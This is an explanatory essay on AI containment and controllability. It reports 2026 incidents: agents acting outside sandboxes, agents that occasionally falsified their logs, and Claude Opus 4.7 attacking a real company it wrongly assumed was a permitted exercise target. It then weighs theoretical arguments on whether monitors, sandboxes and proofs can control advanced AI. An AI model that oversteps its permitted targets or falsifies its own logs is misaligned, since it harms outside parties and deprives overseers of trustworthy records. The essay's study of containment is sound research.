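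The researchers had three main clues that the agents were OpenAI's. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to the company visited the wiki.

Each clue is weak by itself. Azure has many other customers. If OpenAI's agents would almost always use Azure, and a fifth of the other possible operators would too, the Azure addresses multiply the odds in favour of OpenAI by only about five. Anyone can choose a name that mentions OpenAI. The sudden stop is stronger evidence, since an unconnected operator would have had no obvious reason to stop just then. Together the clues made a good case, and OpenAI acknowledged the activity.

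Others then looked for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the names and phrases the agents had reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that another researcher, Andrew Yoon, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Investigators also matched identical strings of data and traced some activity to Azure addresses.

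Satter and Seetharaman found that the investigators disagreed on the number of sites, although all those they spoke to put it above 10. Some disagreement is expected when each group decides for itself how close a match must be. Most of the finds were small, and many were not independently confirmed. The volunteers could usually read what an agent had posted but not tell which company ran it. A copied phrase might also come from a different agent that had read the wiki.

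The company that runs an agent can identify it much better than outsiders can, because it can compare a post with its own records. But identification is not easy even with inside access. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit. Some agents' logs are also unreliable, because agents have occasionally falsified parts of them.

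Premise 5 therefore holds much better inside a sandbox than outside it. An overseer who controls a virtual machine can assign the machine its own credentials, record everything that crosses its boundary and treat whatever runs inside as one system. When an agent acts outside the sandbox, overseers may have to depend on clues and the honesty of whoever ran it.

### When the agent mistakes its target

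A contained agent may also have to work out who is on the other end of a connection. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, it assumed the company was a permitted target because the company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and could be reached from the exercise's network. The model almost never questioned or tested this assumption.

Neither reason was good. Many companies share a name, and an invented name may easily be one already in use. Suppose that, out of 1,000 such exercises, one deliberately includes a real company and 50 use an invented name that happens to match a real company's. If a model finds a real company with the right name, it should then estimate the chance that the company is a permitted target as 1 in 51, or about 2%.

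The second reason is that the model treated the boundary of its sandbox as evidence of what it was allowed to attack. This would have been sensible if the sandbox had worked, because everything within reach would have been part of the exercise. But the open internet connection that let the model reach the company also made the company look like part of the exercise. An agent that infers what is permitted from what it can reach gives no independent protection if the sandbox fails.

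All four runs attacked the same company, so a single unlucky guess doesn't explain the attacks. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But in Claude Mythos 5's replays, stronger signs that the environment was real had made little difference to the model's behaviour. Telling a model whom it is dealing with can therefore prevent some attacks, but only if the model acts on that information.

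Containment can make it harder for an agent to tell whether a company is real or simulated. An agent without internet access can't look up whether the company exists. When researchers make a simulated company realistic so that the agent won't recognise a test, they also make it harder to distinguish from a real one. Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test.

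The person who sets the exercise can identify the target much more easily. Professional security testers normally work from a written list of the systems they may attack, which identifies each system by address rather than only by the company's name. The same list could go into the agent's instructions and into a filter outside the sandbox that blocks every other address. The agent could then still recognise that it had reached the wrong company if the filter failed, and the filter could still stop an agent that ignored the list.

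## Whether advanced AI can be controlled at all

The containment failures of 2026 came from faults that people could find and correct, such as an open connection or a shared store. Some researchers argue that no amount of correction would make a sufficiently advanced system controllable, meaning that humans could keep its actions within limits they choose.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible states. Containment needs much less, since it only has to keep the system out of certain states. It may therefore still be possible to contain a system that isn't controllable in this strict sense.

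### Four kinds of control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Whose judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | The passenger's |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | The passenger's, with some common sense from the car |
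| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | The car's, based on its model of the passenger |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from exercise | The car's |

Yampolskiy argues that none of four types of control (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated) can guarantee both safety and human command. Under explicit control, people can give mistaken, contradictory or malicious orders, and a system that obeys them is unsafe. Under delegated control, the system decides everything, so people are not in charge even if it treats them well. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and each gives up some safety for some command without guaranteeing either.

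The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled is strongest for malicious orders. If anyone can command a powerful system, some people will use it to do harm. A system that refuses them may also refuse everyone else. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring two people to authorise a dangerous action, although the two could conspire.

A weaker part of Yampolskiy's argument is a paradox offered as proof that explicit control is impossible. A system ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys if it obeys and obeys if it disobeys. This shows that no system can follow every possible order, but not that the system would do any harm. A system that responded with an error message would still be within every limit its owner had set.

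The four kinds of control also leave out containment, because they describe how a system interprets orders, whereas containment limits what it can do under any interpretation. A car with a speed limiter can't exceed 100 kilometres per hour, whether it obeys literally or decides for itself to drive its passenger to the gym. Delegation doesn't have to be permanent either, since a company can delegate work to an agent and keep the power to switch it off. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence might get around the limiter and the switch, but that is a separate claim about the strength of barriers, and the four kinds of control do not establish it.

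Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which states that a regulator as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator. It does not show that other regulators must fail, and a fence can keep a bull in a field even though it is a poor model of the bull.

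His conclusion is also more modest than the word "uncontrollable" suggests. He argues that safety and control can't be achieved "with 100% certainty", but accepts that a system that balances autonomy and control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. He considers a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. His main concern is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, where he thinks even a limited risk is too high.

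### The halting problem

A more formal argument against control comes from the theory of computation. A program either halts, meaning it eventually finishes, or runs for ever, and it can be hard to tell which will happen. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every such number is the sum of two primes, is false. Running the program for a year without a result would not show that it runs for ever, because it might stop the next day.

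The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Suppose somebody had written such a program, *H*. A programmer could then use *H* to build a contrary program, *C*, which takes the text of any program *P* and works like this:

1. *C* runs *H* to find out whether *P* would halt if it received its own text as input.
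2. If *H* outputs "halts", *C* goes into an endless loop.
3. If *H* outputs "runs for ever", *C* stops.

When *C* receives its own text as input, it runs for ever if *H* outputs "halts" and halts if *H* outputs "runs for ever". *H* is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what *H* was supposed to do.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this result to show that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. They suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists and derive a contradiction:

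1. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that this step cannot affect anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* halts on *I*, and does none if *T* runs for ever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker. If the checker outputs "harmful", *T* halts. If it outputs "harmless", *T* does not halt.
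5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the harm-checker solves the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, *T* could be a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and the harmful routine could delete every invoice in a company's billing system. To classify this program correctly, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

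The proof is sound, but its relevance to containment depends on an assumption and a definition. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including HaltHarm. They also define a machine as containable only if some control strategy both stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Containment in that sense requires prediction, which a sandbox does not do. If the invoices are in a folder that HaltHarm cannot change, they are safe whether or not *T* halts.

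Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. The number of possible states makes this impractical. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

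### Proving particular programs safe

The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. The busy beaver, an example Alfonseca and colleagues give, has since illustrated this. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many marks as possible before it halts, and no general method can identify one. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the best known program with five states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 others had not been shown to run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, a group of mostly amateur researchers, settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof.

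A developer who relies on this reply has to build a system she can analyse, rather than use whatever training produces. Alfonseca and colleagues thought this would be useless for a superintelligence, because proofs of correctness worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Proof methods have since become much more powerful, as Anthropic's recent work on ordinary software shows. But an agent that can write and run code can also run HaltHarm, so analysing the agent alone can't predict everything it might do.

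A second way around the theorem is to let the checker reject some harmless programs. It could accept a program only if it has a proof that the program is safe. This checker would reject the Goldbach version of HaltHarm until somebody proved the conjecture, but it would never accept a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm was right. How practical this is depends on how many useful programs the checker rejects, and programmers can often reduce that number by rewriting a program to make the proof easier.

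Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related conflict between caution and ability. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be AGI. The result depends heavily on the words "never" and "always". A system that declined to answer one in a million of the questions a person could answer would not count as AGI, but it might still be useful.

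*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes more broadly from similar theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Unpredictable behavior is compatible with control by limits, just as a sealed cylinder can hold a gas even though nobody can predict where a particular molecule will go.

### Systems built to stop

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and propose to avoid it by building AI systems that always halt. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps. Its input also has a fixed length of *L* bits, so in principle someone could test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. For an input of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, testing them all would take about 40 billion years at a trillion tests per second.

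They therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A judge function, which is itself a program, approves or rejects the output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but it takes extra computing time and some answers are lost.

The guarantee can fail once a model runs in a loop. The billing agent works in rounds until the tests pass, and if the tests can never pass, it might never stop. A counter in the harness that ends the job after 200 rounds would restore the guarantee. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting a cost that grows with time from the value of its results:

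*U* = *R* − α*e*<sup>β*t*</sup>

Here *R* is the reward for what the system achieves, *t* is its running time, and α and β set the size and growth rate of the penalty for running longer. If no result is worth more than 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The counter is more reliable because it works whatever the system's goals are, whereas the formula works only if training makes the system aim for a high *U*.

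Systems that must halt can't do open-ended work, such as running a service indefinitely. They can also still cause harm. An agent could delete the invoices in its first round, or start a job on another company's server that continues after the agent has stopped. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes it possible, in principle, to check a system for alignment, and say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

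### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can watch each action a program takes and stop the program just before it breaks a rule, without having to predict its behavior beforehand. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules this method can enforce.

For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program at its next attempt to send. This works for any program, including HaltHarm, because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program would do next.

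Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo it. The table applies his result to several rules.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing after reading a file | Yes | The forbidden message is a single action |
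| Open only files that the account has a right to use | Yes | Each attempt to open a file is a single action |
| Reveal nothing about a customer's income | Not exactly | It depends on what the program would have done with a different income |
| Eventually serve every customer who has paid | No | The program could always do so later |
| Never keep a customer waiting more than ten seconds | No | Stopping the program does not stop the clock |

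The rule about income matters most for containment. In Lampson's example of a tax program, a £20 bill reveals nothing about a customer's income if everyone pays £20, but it does if richer customers pay £21. A monitor that checks only one bill can't distinguish these cases. It can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as Lampson's published price list, but this also blocks some harmless behaviour, including any justified discount.

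In practice, Schneider's method also requires that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor observes every relevant action. He warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep within it, and that whoever writes a rule against sending messages has to find them all. Such a rule would not have covered the message board of OpenAI's agents, for example, unless its author had counted writing files to the shared store as sending.

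### Whether harm can be written as a rule

All these replies need a definition of harm that a program can apply, and a monitor needs one in terms of actions it can observe. Some harms are easy to define this way, with rules such as "do not open the password file" or "do not change anything outside the project folder". A company can also write rules for some harms that depend on quantity, such as a limit of £500 on the refunds an agent can give in a day.

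Other harms depend on what happens after the action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, including who follows it. A rule against advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

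The same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. An oracle's forecast that a bank will fail is useful to a regulator but dangerous if depositors read it. No rule about the forecast's wording can separate these cases, but a rule about who may receive it can. The usual approach is to forbid a whole class of actions that includes the harmful ones, as this rule does. This works well when people need few of the forbidden actions, but badly for an agent whose job is to advise, negotiate or write software for others to run, because almost anything it does could be harmful in some circumstances.

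### Proposals for provable guarantees

Some researchers want to replace monitoring with mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an advanced AI, because however intelligent a system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". As with the boxed system that writes mathematical proofs, an untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof.

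Their plan has three main parts:

- **Proof-carrying code** comes with a proof that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it may and may not do.
- **Provably compliant hardware** refuses to run any other code. A processor of this kind would reject an AI system that lacked a valid proof.
- **Provable contracts** extend the same check to physical actions, so that a DNA synthesis machine, for example, would produce a sequence only after checking a proof of safety.

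Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs carrying such proofs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. People would instead use AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code. Nobody has shown how to turn everything a large language model can do into a program that people could verify, so this approach would lose many of the model's abilities.

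They suggest starting with easier specifications, such as requiring that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Proof that a system met this specification would have ruled out the software flaws that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from using real credentials that users had left exposed.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework has three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the AI itself does not have to be understandable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode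 everything that people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3, roughly where the rules of a sandbox belong.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for *n* steps, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in reality with a probability of at least:

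(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

If ε is 0.1% and the system takes 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only about 37%. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% would require a model that is wrong at most about once in a million steps.

### The objection that the world resists exact modelling

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal errors of certain kinds, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

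Biology is even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion far more complicated cells. According to the essay, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole body for years. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

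A reader's comment on the essay replies that a weaker proof would be enough. A DNA machine could come with a proof that it cannot make any pathogen on a list of known ones. This rule about observable actions is far more practical than a simulated body, but it gives no protection against a dangerous virus that is not on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that developers can require the system to be safe for a wide range of human responses instead of predicting exactly what a person will do. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is less convincing, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a defender who wants a guarantee needs one that covers every plan. An accurate model inside an AI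 also would not help people who could not read it.

The essay also points out that even a perfect proof about a machine's design does not show that the machine as built matches the design. Someone has to inspect the machine. Containment has the same problem, since someone has to check that a sandbox's network connection is closed.

### What people have proved since

The verifier has improved much faster than the other two components. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that such proofs were previously too expensive for almost everyone.

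Proofs matter for containment because, unlike tests, they can rule out whole classes of flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. A decade ago the HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested software built on a verified kernel called seL4. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, developers could build sandboxes from far more parts that attackers cannot break by exploiting bugs in the code.

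The proof checker is then itself a barrier, and AI agents have found flaws in one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the developers of Lean, a widely used system for computer-checked proofs, added four more checkers in response to flaws found in August. Claude, under close supervision, wrote a proof that one of these checkers is consistent, meaning that it will not accept contradictory results. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and faults in the software that runs the checker could still cause errors, so users can compare the results of several checkers built in different ways. Lean's new command for rechecking a proof also runs in a sandbox by default.

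A checked proof also establishes only its formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises people to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. For a sandbox, the equivalent test is whether the proved rule is the right one. For example, a proof that Claude Cowork's filter worked as designed would not have stopped the leak through an approved address.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans to match this uneven progress. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", here meaning a system, not a person, that checks the AI's actions. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled a plan to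 fund specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested a verified firewall as an early demonstration.

By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and the programme had turned to verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

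### Where people now stand

People who think superintelligence can't be controlled generally conclude that nobody should build it. Yampolskiy has since urged developers to make narrow tools instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but their case doesn't depend on a proof that control is impossible. Yudkowsky said earlier, in a remark Yampolskiy quotes, that he would feel relaxed about solving the problem given 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. On this view, control may be possible in principle, but people won't get enough time or enough attempts to achieve it.

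Others expect imperfect safeguards to be enough if there are several of them. OpenAI and Anthropic now take this approach, which works best if the safeguards fail independently. It gives much less protection if one cause can defeat them all, and a system that can deceive its monitors and find holes in its sandbox might do that. Optimism about alignment is a further reason for confidence. Yampolskiy quotes Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 80% after allowing for the views of others, partly because designers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals.

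The two sides also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year would add up to about 9.5% over a century. But if better methods halved the annual risk every ten years, the total over all future time would be about 2%. The case for layered safeguards therefore depends on whether they improve faster than the systems they confine, and theorems about computation cannot settle that.

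One company's safeguards don't restrict anyone else's AI. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that the "global" control problem has no solution, because even if one system is provably safe, somebody could release another of similar ability with no restrictions. This is a claim about what people will do rather than a mathematical result, and laws or agreements could make such a release less likely.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

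"Control" could mean any of Yampolskiy's four kinds here, or only the power to switch a system off. The difference matters because a company could meet a requirement for human oversight by having someone approve every action, a practice that led to approval fatigue among users of Claude Code. Independent checks would be more demanding if they included attempts to break the limits. Supporters of a halt want a limit on how capable a system anyone may build, but the compact's four subjects do not include one.
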